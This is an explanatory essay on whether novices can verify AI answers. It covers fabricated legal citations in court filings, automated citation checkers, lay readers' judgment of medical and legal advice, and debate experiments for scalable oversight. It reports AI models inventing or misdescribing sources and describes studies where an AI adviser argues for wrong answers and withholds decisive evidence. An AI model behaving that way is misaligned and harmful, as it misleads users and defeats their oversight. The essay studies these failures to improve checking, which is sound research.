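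Most of the people caught were representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in October and found that 885 of 1,492 (59%) involved self-represented people and 587 involved lawyers. The self-represented share is higher in two other collections. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* puts it at 81% of 295 Australian cases of AI misuse, and Law360 Canada puts it at 87 of 111 (78%) Canadian decisions involving fictitious cases.

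For comparison, people without lawyers (excluding prisoners) accounted for 16.8% of civil filings in American federal courts in 2025, according to Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Charlotin's database also covers state courts, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is large. People without lawyers may use AI more, or may not know that it invents cases. A list of people who were caught isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

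Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, since hundreds of lawyers made the same mistake. One litigant in Charlotin's notes, a former solicitor in England, cited at least 27 cases that the solicitors' regulator could not find, and admitted that he had never checked them. The court ordered him to pay £24,727 in costs. In Utah, a firm's lawyers filed a document without reviewing it. It cited a nonexistent case that a law clerk had got from ChatGPT.

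Scientists also fail to look up references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) cites an audit of the 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The audit found made-up references in 53 of them. The authors and reviewers could easily have looked these references up. So a check that takes little effort and almost no knowledge can still fail to catch errors because nobody does it.

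### When the AI stops making sources up

Made-up cases may be disappearing. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and that he mostly credits better AI models for the decline. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* summarises an analysis, reported by *Nature*, in which newer models almost never cited academic sources that don't exist. The analysis was a blog post and was not peer reviewed.

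The free models that many people without lawyers use may lag behind. For *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 had an error rate of 6.57%, significantly higher than some earlier models. At that rate, if errors are independent, about half of documents with ten citations would contain at least one bad citation.

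If models do stop inventing sources, a novice gains less than it seems. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors in court documents, in which 53% were made-up cases, 26% were real cases wrongly described and 20% were false quotations. Suppose, roughly in line with this, that 10 of every 100 citations an AI gives are wrong, five because the case doesn't exist and five because it doesn't support the claim. Someone who checks that every case exists removes the first five and is left with 95 citations, of which five (5.3%) are wrong. A model that never invented cases would save her those checks, but she would still have the five citations that don't support their claims, which checking for existence doesn't catch.

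The true share of misdescribed cases is probably higher than 26%, because a judge or an opposing lawyer can spot a made-up case much faster than a subtly misdescribed one. One Israeli judge caught a false quotation because it was attributed to one of her own judgments, which didn't contain the words or deal with the legal question at issue.

In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a judge in Washington state describes a document, probably written by a chatbot, that cited and explained the law correctly, but none of that law was relevant to the case. The person who filed it could have read every source and found nothing wrong.

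### Automatic citation checkers

If people won't look sources up, software could do it. Liu and colleagues at Princeton put five kinds of citation error into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 look for them with access to legal databases and the web. It caught every non-existent case, 97.1% of citations whose case name and reference number pointed to different cases, 84.0% of real cases cited for something they don't say, and 82.6% of misquotations.

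The system caught only 18.2% of wrong page references, because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. The baker would have the same problem. Liu and colleagues argue that courts should give people without lawyers free access to all published decisions. Their post reports what share of bad citations the system caught, but not how often it rejected good ones.

Kim and colleagues measured both rates for academic references. They assembled 1,036 correct references and 1,490 with faults of 14 kinds, from an invented paper to a real paper with the wrong authors. The table applies their results to 1,000 references, 20 of them faulty, a 2% rate they consider realistic for a conference.

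| Checker | Faulty references flagged (of 20) | Correct references flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the reference's permanent identifier (DOI) | 4 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 10 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 18 | 151 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 18 | 688 |
| Lookup program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 20 | 36 |

Claude Opus 4.7 finds nearly all the faults, but only about one in nine of its flags is correct. The combination in the last row does far better. However, Kim and colleagues built the lookup program alongside the test, and they treat its result as an upper limit.

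Letting GPT-5.1 search databases by itself, with up to five lookups per reference, raised the share of faulty references it caught from 83.7% to 96.7%, but it also raised the share of correct references it flagged from 41.1% to 47.8%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and real papers are often missing from some databases. A novice who assumes a reference is made up because one database doesn't list it makes the same mistake. On papers published after its training, GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of the correct references even without searching.

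False alarms matter less to the baker than to a conference screening thousands of papers. If one in ten of the AI's references is faulty, about four in ten of Opus 4.7's flags would be right, but she has perhaps ten references and can look up the flagged ones herself. The checkers that Kim and colleagues tested examine only titles, authors, dates and similar details, so they can help her with only the first question.

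### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025). When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked a link in that summary in 1% of cases. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those searches, compared with 15% of searches without a summary. Many of these searches were probably for trivial things, and people who didn't click may not have relied on the answer.

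People describe themselves as more careful than that. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT and similar tools. Of those who used them, 38% said they always verify the answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Some who claimed to verify everything also accepted AI summaries without question. Other surveys find less checking. In one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which Ryser and colleagues cite, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

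Some of the 51% who check selectively told Ryser and colleagues that they check the answers that seem strange. The double curse affects that choice too, because a made-up case about repair clauses would look normal to the baker. One participant had a better rule, checking more when a mistake would matter more and when they knew less about the subject.

Experts don't reliably check citations either, even in their own field. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists judged an AI's answers to questions about their own papers. They readily noticed wrong or incomplete answers. A list of 20 kinds of error then appeared to help them see problems they had overlooked, particularly citation errors and subtle fabrications. The study had no comparison group, so a second look without the list might have helped as much.

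Whether people check an AI's answer depends partly on how much effort checking takes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked 731 people across five studies to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when an explanation made checking the AI easier than solving a hard maze themselves, but this benefit shrank when the explanation was hard to follow. They also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn more money for being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

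A link to a forty-page judgment takes much more effort to use than one that opens at the right paragraph. The maze studies suggest that people would check more if links opened at the right place. But checking a maze takes no expertise, since anyone can see whether a path hits a wall. A link to the right paragraph would help the baker with the second question but not with the fourth.

### Whether looking helps

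Some people are very good at judging sources on subjects they know little about. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew (2019) watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. In one task, participants compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, compared with half the historians and a fifth of the students.

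The historians and students mostly stayed on the page, reading the articles and noting features like a professional-looking logo or a list of references. The fact-checkers left almost at once and opened new tabs to look up what others said about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading.

The historians evaluate documents for a living, and the fact-checkers were not doctors, so skill at searching separated the groups. This is the best evidence so far that a person can learn to check an answer without learning to produce it, which Kruger and Dunning's logic lesson could not show. But the groups were small, and the participants had to find out who was behind a website, which is part of the third question. A fact-checker couldn't use the same search to find out whether a particular claim about a child's fever is right.

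Searching without that skill can do harm. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people rated news articles as true or false, some after being told to search online first. Searching made people more likely to believe the false articles, by about 19% in the first experiment.

Part of the reason is that some people searched for the article's own headline or web address. Of those searches, 77% returned at least one unreliable site among the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. False stories often use wording that few reliable sites repeat, so a search for that wording finds other copies of the story. The baker would have the same problem if she pasted the AI's sentence about repair clauses into a search engine and found a blog that had copied it from another AI.

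A source can also influence people who never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones, but those who opened the citations trusted the answers less. A fifth of the people in Ryser and colleagues' survey suggested that AI systems should consistently name their sources to reduce invented answers. For the many people who don't open the sources, that would mostly make the answers more convincing.

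Ding and colleagues measured trust, though, and a drop in trust is an improvement only if the answer is wrong. They also let people choose whether to open the citations. The people who clicked may already have been suspicious, in which case clicking didn't cause all of the drop.

### What source links would have to do

When people don't open the links in an AI's answers, the links make them accept more answers, both right and wrong. Opening the links may help them reject the wrong ones. As an invented example, suppose a novice accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones when there are no links. If there are links but the novice doesn't open them, these figures rise to 70% and 60%. If the novice opens the links, the figures are 80% and 30%.

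If 1% of people open the links, as in Pew's data, novices as a group accept about 60% of the wrong answers, ten percentage points more than they would without links. They also accept more of the right answers, so the links make them accept answers more often without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Novices accept fewer wrong answers than they would without links only if more than a third of people open the links.

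To replace these invented numbers, researchers would need to measure how accurately people judge answers, not how much they trust them. They would give novices a mix of right and wrong answers on subjects such as tenancy, medicines and tax, and randomly assign each person to see no sources, see links they can ignore, or open every link before deciding. Random assignment prevents suspicious people, who click more, from skewing the results. A fourth group would first have a short lesson in lateral reading.

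The wrong answers would have to be wrong in different ways. Some would cite a source that doesn't exist, some a real source that says something else, some an outdated source, and some a sound source that doesn't apply to the case. If the people who had to open the links caught more of the first two kinds than the people without links, but no more of the others, links would be a good check on whether an AI has misreported its sources and a poor one on whether its advice is right. If they also grew more confident in the answers whose sources were sound but didn't apply, links would be worse than no links for those answers. A lesson in lateral reading ought to help most with unreliable sources, and if it did, a school or a library could teach people to spot them even if those people will never study law or medicine.

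## Advice that offers nothing quick to test

If the sources don't settle a question, a novice can still follow the AI's advice and see what happens. People judge plumbers this way, and it works because they can see whether the tap still drips. Medical, legal and business advice is harder to judge by results, which often come late, depend on much besides the advice, or never appear.

### Late, noisy and unseen results

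A 35-year-old who asks an AI how to divide her pension savings between shares and bonds will find out at 65 how well the advice worked, when it is too late to choose again. She also won't be able to use the result to decide whether to trust the AI with her next question, because its maker will have replaced the model many times by then.

Other results come quickly but reveal little. Suppose a sore throat clears up within a week for 90% of people who get the right advice and 80% of those who get the wrong advice. Treating "still ill after a week" as a sign of bad advice would catch 20% of wrong answers and reject 10% of right ones. If 10% of the AI's answers are wrong, 9% of the answers that pass this check are still wrong. A clinic with a thousand patients could easily see the difference between 90% and 80%, but a single patient sees only one outcome.

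The baker sees only the results of the choice she makes. If the AI wrongly tells her to pay for the roof, she pays, and nobody tells her that a court would have sided with her. If it wrongly tells her to refuse, the landlord's lawyer will soon explain the mistake. Even if the AI makes both mistakes equally often, she will notice only the second kind. A shopkeeper who turns down a second site on an AI's advice also never sees what it would have earned.

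When no useful result is coming, a novice has to judge the advice by reading it.

### Lay readers and medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how well lay people do this. They took 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, answer them too. Four doctors rated the AI's answers, 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

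One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest drain. The AI said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. To someone who has never heard of the condition, the AI's answer can easily seem more careful than the doctor's.

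In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten answers drawn from 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 by doctors. They didn't know who had written them.

| Lay readers' ratings | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share rated valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
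| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

In the first row, the readers have a catch rate of 13% and a false alarm rate of 5%. If an AI were wrong 10% of the time, 9.2% of the answers they accepted would be wrong, so reading the answer would help them about as much as waiting a week helps the patient with the sore throat. Even the gap between the 95% of right answers and the 87% of wrong answers they accepted could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12).

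However, the experiment may make lay readers look worse than they were, because some of the "inaccurate" answers they accepted may have been good. The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the doctors had marked "maybe", meaning the information was debatable or depended on the situation. Those doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other doctors rated AI and human answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas doctors who knew the source marked the AI's answers down.

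There is also weak evidence that readers noticed a difference between the accurate and inaccurate answers. In another experiment, 100 people rated the same answers, labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI help. Trust in the accurate AI answers averaged 4.55 out of 5 with the doctor label and 4.10 with the AI label. For the inaccurate answers, the label made no detectable difference. If readers couldn't tell the two kinds apart, the doctor label should have raised trust in both, but with about 33 people per label, this pattern could also be chance.

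Shekar and colleagues supplied both the questions and the answers, so these results can't be due to lay people asking poor questions. But the participants only imagined being patients, and a real patient could compare an answer with her own symptoms and ask for more detail.

### Lay readers and legal advice

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three similar experiments on legal advice with 288 people living in the UK. They wrote 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts in a Reddit forum, and collected answers from specialist lawyers and from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Each participant saw all 18 questions, nine with a lawyer's answer and nine with ChatGPT's, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

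Fifty people who didn't know who had written the advice gave the AI's answers an average rating of 7.23 and the lawyers' answers 6.74. In a repeat with 78 new people, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. Another 50 people who knew the source rated the two about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30.

The AI and the lawyer sometimes gave conflicting advice. One client wanted a metal fence, but the council had refused permission and told him to put up a basic timber one. The AI advised him to comply. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is a listed building or in a protected area. A client who followed the AI's advice might never learn that he was entitled to build the metal fence.

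Schneiders and colleagues didn't assess whether the advice was accurate, so they can't show that people who preferred the AI judged badly. The AI may have given better answers to some of the questions. Its answers were shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, but harder to read, and the researchers suggest participants may have mistaken complexity for quality.

In the third experiment, 110 people guessed whether a lawyer or the AI had written each answer. They could tell a lawyer's answer from an AI's 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Shekar and colleagues' participants could not do this with medical answers. Either way, recognising an AI's style is a different skill from recognising its mistakes.

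### When the question is the problem

In these experiments, lay people judged answers to other people's questions. A novice using an AI also has to ask the question, and if she leaves out an important fact, good advice about what she described may still be wrong for her.

Two of the legal questions show how this happens. In one, a man wrote that his father had received a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law" after getting stuck on a speed bump. The AI repeated the name of the law and described the offence as obstructing the road, but the lawyer presumed the man meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, whose section 5 covers breaking an order that applies to a particular road. In the other, a landlord had told a tenant she could keep a dog, then threatened to evict her under a "no pets" clause. The lawyer warned that the promise might not count if the lease allowed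 only written changes. The tenant hadn't said whether hers did, presumably because she didn't know it mattered.

The double curse may therefore start before the AI answers, since knowing which facts to mention can take the same knowledge as answering the question. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, examines how users leave out context and ask leading questions, which can push a model into agreeing with them. It shows that people ask badly, but not how often they get wrong advice as a result.

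In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, summarised in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), language models working alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of medical scenarios. When 1,298 members of the public worked through scenarios, those using the same models identified the correct condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

Those two figures fit very different explanations. Suppose nobody found the condition without the AI's help. If people judged the answers badly, the models might have named the right condition in 95% of conversations, with people accepting it only 36% of the time. If people described the scenarios badly, the models might have been right in only 36% of conversations, with people accepting the right answer 95% of the time. An equal mixture of the two problems, with both rates at 59%, would also give a result of about 34.5%.

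*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* favours the explanation that patients ask badly. It argues that medical tests give models cases that are already clearly described, whereas patients have to describe their own, and it cites Bean and colleagues' result as support. Their figures are consistent with this explanation, but they would look the same if patients had described everything well and then ignored the right answer.

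A correct answer can also be hard to use. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots advise patients on seeking care, warns against long replies that combine home treatment, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, because a lay user may not know what to do now. A patient who needs care may therefore stay at home even after asking a good question and believing the answer.

### Outsiders at work

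In 2023, more than 750 consultants at Boston Consulting Group took part in an experiment with GPT-4. On a creative task about new products, around 90% improved, and BCG reports that those using GPT-4 performed 40% better than those without it. The researchers also chose a business problem beyond GPT-4's ability, and consultants who used it on that problem did worse than those who didn't.

The second result looks like poor judgment of the AI's answer. Consultants working alone could often solve the problem, so some of those who used GPT-4 must have accepted a wrong answer they could have improved on. The consultants had business training, and novices would have been less likely to notice the error. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) marks the research's formal publication in March 2026, but the experiment is now mainly of historical interest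 because current models can do many things that GPT-4 could not.

In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) studied people working outside their own occupation. Their experiment involved 78 employees of the British firm IG Group, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI helps employees learn faster but hits an 'expertise wall'*. Participants planned and then wrote an article for the company's website, and the researchers randomly gave some of them access to the firm's own AI tools.

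The researchers explain in Fortune (2026) that web analysts regularly write these articles, marketing specialists do related work but don't usually write them, and technology specialists (data scientists and software developers) do neither.

With AI, the outsiders planned articles about as well as the web analysts. The marketing specialists also matched the analysts at writing them, but the technology specialists did not. Vendraminelli and colleagues use the term "GenAI wall" for the point where AI stops closing the gap.

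The marketing specialists' success is good news for people who know something about a subject but don't practise it. It fits Laughlin and Ellis's condition that people need to know enough to recognise a right answer, which may be less than they need to know to find one.

Part of the technology specialists' problem seems to be judging the AI's draft. Charter reports that one data scientist cut buzzwords from the draft because he preferred articles that were "clear and direct". It also notes that these articles have to follow marketing practice, so he may have mistakenly cut wording that belonged there. He had only his own taste to go by, because he couldn't try the article on its readers before submitting it.

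The technology specialists planned well with AI before writing, so their weaker articles probably didn't come from poor outlines. They may still have given the tool worse instructions when writing. Comparing each finished article with the AI's first draft would help identify the problem. If the technology specialists' first drafts were as good as the marketing specialists' and got worse with editing, the problem was how they judged the drafts, but if the drafts were already worse, the problem was their instructions.

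Vendraminelli draws a broader conclusion about expertise in an article on the American Association for Physician Leadership's site: "No technology can substitute for it." The marketing specialists' articles suggest that technology can substitute for part of that expertise for some people and tasks.

### What better models change

Shekar and colleagues tested a model that doctors rated as inaccurate 44% of the time. Their readers rejected 13% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. At those rates, about 42% of the answers they accepted from that model would be wrong. If the readers rejected answers at the same rates with a model that was wrong 5% of the time, 4.6% of the answers they accepted would be wrong, and with a model that was wrong 1% of the time, 0.9% would be. The readers would get much better advice even though they were no better at judging it.

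How much poor judgement matters depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm an error would do. Suppose wrong advice about the roof would cost the baker $10,000 and a lawyer would charge $300. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and she catches 13% of its errors, relying on it would lose her about $435 on average, so the lawyer is worth paying. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the expected loss is $87 and she is better off without a lawyer. With a medicine that can kill at the wrong dose, even a 1% error rate may be far too high.

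But a model doesn't have a single error rate, because its accuracy depends partly on what the user can tell it. One example is triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 survey by the health research organisation KFF, in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. It also cites a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, underrated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overrated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that needed only home care.

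*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the first figure is a poor basis for comparison because it pools 16 variants of each case. On the reference variants alone, ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of one of four emergencies, but four cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The same paper tested six models on 60 reference cases and found that they did better when a case included objective data, meaning findings from tests or an examination. When the models answered in free text, they were right in 84.7% of judgements on cases with such data and 72.6% on cases with symptoms alone. With objective data, most of the errors were too urgent (76, compared with 34 that were not urgent enough), while with symptoms alone slightly more were not urgent enough (103, compared with 94 that were too urgent).

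Someone at home with a pain in her side can usually report only her symptoms. She may describe them perfectly and still get a worse answer from an AI than a doctor would, because the doctor can examine her and order a blood test. Missing facts are a third problem, separate from asking badly and judging badly, and the solution is to get them.

### Separating bad asking from bad judging

Of the experiments with lay people, only Shekar and colleagues' tested judging answers separately from asking for them and also had some measure of which answers were wrong. Bean and colleagues' participants both asked the questions and judged the answers, as did the employees at IG Group.

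*ELICITED* (2026), a test for AI triage systems, shows how to separate the two stages. In its first experiment, each AI model questions the same simulated patient, and the researchers examine what it finds out and how that changes a fixed reader's assessment of urgency. In the second, every model judges urgency from the same finished conversation. Researchers could do the same with people.

Researchers would start by giving each novice a folder of facts about a legal or medical case and letting her question an AI until she was satisfied. Lawyers and doctors would question the same AI about the same folders. The legal cases could come from recently decided disputes, so the researchers would already know the outcomes. If the AI's final advice was right more often for the professionals, the difference would measure how much accuracy the novices lost by asking worse questions, and the researchers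 could see which facts the novices had never mentioned.

In the second stage, new novices would read finished conversations, half ending in right advice and half in wrong advice, and decide whether to follow the advice. This would show how often they reject wrong advice (the catch rate) and right advice (the false alarm rate). The readers have to be new because someone who left out a fact she thought was unimportant is unlikely to notice that the answer ignores it.

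Current models might not make enough mistakes for such a study. Collecting 170 wrong answers from an AI that is wrong 5% of the time would take about 3,400 conversations. The researchers could instruct the AI to argue for a wrong conclusion in some conversations, as the Auckland programming course did by planting bugs, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

In an invented example, the AI's advice is right in 95% of professionals' conversations and 60% of novices', and novice readers follow 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. Novices who both ask the AI and judge its advice themselves would then follow right advice in 54% of cases and wrong advice in 32%.

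| What changes | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 32% |
| Novices ask as well as professionals | 85.5% | 4% |
| Novices follow only 20% of wrong advice | 54% | 8% |

With these numbers, better judging would protect many novices from wrong advice, but only better asking would also get them the right advice. The first stage could therefore include an AI that asks about the important facts before giving advice, a behaviour that *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* proposes to test. If novices using that AI got the right advice nearly as often as the professionals did, developers could fix much of the problem without novices having to learn any law or medicine.

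## Whether software or a second AI can do the checking

The lay readers in the medical study caught about one wrong answer in eight by reading. A novice who can't do better alone could get help, most cheaply from a program or a second AI. It could reject bad answers before she sees them, or point to something in the answer that she can check herself.

### Confirming a flaw that somebody else found

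As Wentworth's critic argued about software, a flaw is easier to confirm than to find, because the person confirming it only has to look in one place. If a second AI told the baker that her leap-year program gets 1900 wrong, she could look up whether 1900 was a leap year in a minute.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in an AI model. When the model judged whole solutions to research-level mathematics problems, it gave a wrong solution a higher rejection score than a right one 68% of the time (guessing would give 50%). When it judged single proposed errors, it scored a real, fatal error above a trivial or imaginary one 90% of the time. The second figure applies only after the error has been found.

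Nie and colleagues then built a system in which one part suggests possible errors and another part tests each suggestion. They set it to reject at most 5% of correct solutions. It caught 58% of the wrong solutions to the research-level problems, compared with 36% when the same model voted on whole solutions 16 times. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because the researchers chose the cut-off on the same problems they used for the test. With stronger models, the system also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they gave it. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

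A novice could benefit from such a system without understanding any mathematics. If 10% of an AI's answers were wrong, a filter with these rates would reduce the error rate among the answers that reach her to 4.7%.

Critics also report flaws that don't exist, and here the novice's own judgement could help. Suppose a critic finds a real flaw in 60% of wrong answers and an imaginary one in 20% of right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, it flags 60 wrong answers and 180 right ones. If the novice always believes it, she throws out 180 good answers, and 5.3% of those she keeps are wrong. If she can recognise nine in ten of the real flaws and dismiss nine in ten of the imaginary ones, she throws out only 18 good answers, but 5.0% of those she keeps are still wrong. Being able to confirm flaws lets her keep more good answers, but it doesn't help with the 40 wrong answers in which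 the critic found no flaw.

### Two AIs arguing before a judge

In 2018 the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either AI. The AIs would point out flaws in each other's arguments. The honest one should usually win if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, like the baker with her lease, is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

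The first tests with people were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about them, using supporting quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per story to choose between the two answers. They chose better when they could see the quotations, but adding the arguments did not help them further. Clicking on a quotation took workers to that passage in the story, so the part that helped also showed them where to look.

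In a follow-up by the same group, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), other writers added counter-arguments. The 16 judges had done well in a trial round and had up to five minutes per judgement. They were right slightly less often with the arguments than without them, though the difference could be due to chance.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), using stronger debaters and judges who could not see the story at all. Their 19 participants, mostly from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser, who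 argued for the wrong answer half the time. Before hearing any arguments, judges nearly always rated the two answers about equally likely.

The lone adviser fooled the judges 40% of the time when arguing for the wrong answer. Since the judges were right 74% of the time overall, they must have rejected about 12% of right answers. If an AI were wrong 10% of the time and novices judged its answers as accurately as these judges did, about 4.8% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. With the debate figures, about 2.1% would be wrong.

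The gain from debate is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and Michael and colleagues added the single-adviser sessions late in the project. However, their analysis of the mistakes makes the gain more believable. In 52% of the wrong judgements after talking to a single adviser, the adviser was hiding the decisive evidence and the judge failed to draw it out. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to reveal that evidence.

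Debate made no difference when GPT-4 did the arguing. GPT-4 quoted the story much less than people did, and it argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if its answer was wrong and 74% if its answer was right. Current models can probably argue more convincingly for both right and wrong answers, which would make a lone dishonest adviser more dangerous and a debate opponent more useful.

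Later researchers trained models to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that an AI judge did better with debate than with a single adviser on both easy and hard questions.

| Who argued | Who judged | Right without debate | Right with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | People with limited time to read the story | 74.8% (quotations only) | 72.2% |
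| Mostly student debaters | People who could not see the story | 74% (one adviser) | 84% |
| GPT-4 | People who could not see the story | 80% (one adviser) | 78% |
| Models trained to debate, easy questions | An AI | 73.5% (one adviser) | 82.5% |
| Models trained to debate, hard questions | An AI | 56.7% (one adviser) | 65.7% |

In the last of these studies, when two advisers replaced the debate, the judge did nearly as well on easy questions (82.2%) and got part of the gain on hard ones (62.0%). A second round of debate added nothing, so the judge may get much of the benefit from hearing the other side once.

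### A missing text and a missing skill

In most of these experiments, the judge could read as well as the debaters and lacked only access to the story, so the judge could understand the right passage once an honest debater quoted it. The baker already has her lease. A second AI could quote the repair clause to her without telling her anything new, because she doesn't know how courts interpret it.

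Michael and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether their result would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning skill.

Two studies suggest that debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge, helps most when the judge lacks information the debaters have. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped when the text was hidden from the judge, but helped less when the judge could see it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned a side to argue. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge lacked a text the debaters could see and gave mixed results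 on other tasks.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to testing a judge who lacks a skill, though again with AI judges. The judge saw the whole problem, either a programming task or an abstract puzzle about coloured grids, and a stronger model's answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed with that answer. Debate beat a single adviser in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, the judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often. Most of the gain came from a single critique.

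In one of the successful pairs, the judge could solve 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the model it was judging solved 62.5%. So a judge that usually can't produce the answer can still use a critic.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, neither condition was met. The judges checked the answer much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. With only five pairs, this is a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues say.

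The critic's claim can be tested if it is "this program fails on the following input", but not if it is about how to read the baker's lease.

### Explanations and solutions written for the checker

An AI can also explain its own answer. Parrish and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Bansal and colleagues pointed out that explanations had helped people mostly in experiments where the AI was better at the task than they were. When people and the AI were about equally good, explanations brought no significant gain. People may therefore have done better simply by following a better adviser, which can be sensible for a novice but isn't a way of checking the answer.

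Chenglei Si and colleagues compared AI explanations with search results as aids for judging whether factual claims were true. The two helped about equally overall. Explanations were quicker to use, but they misled people when the explanations were wrong. Showing explanations for both sides reduced this problem but didn't make people more accurate than search results did. This resembles the early debate experiments, in which quotations from the story helped but arguments about it didn't.

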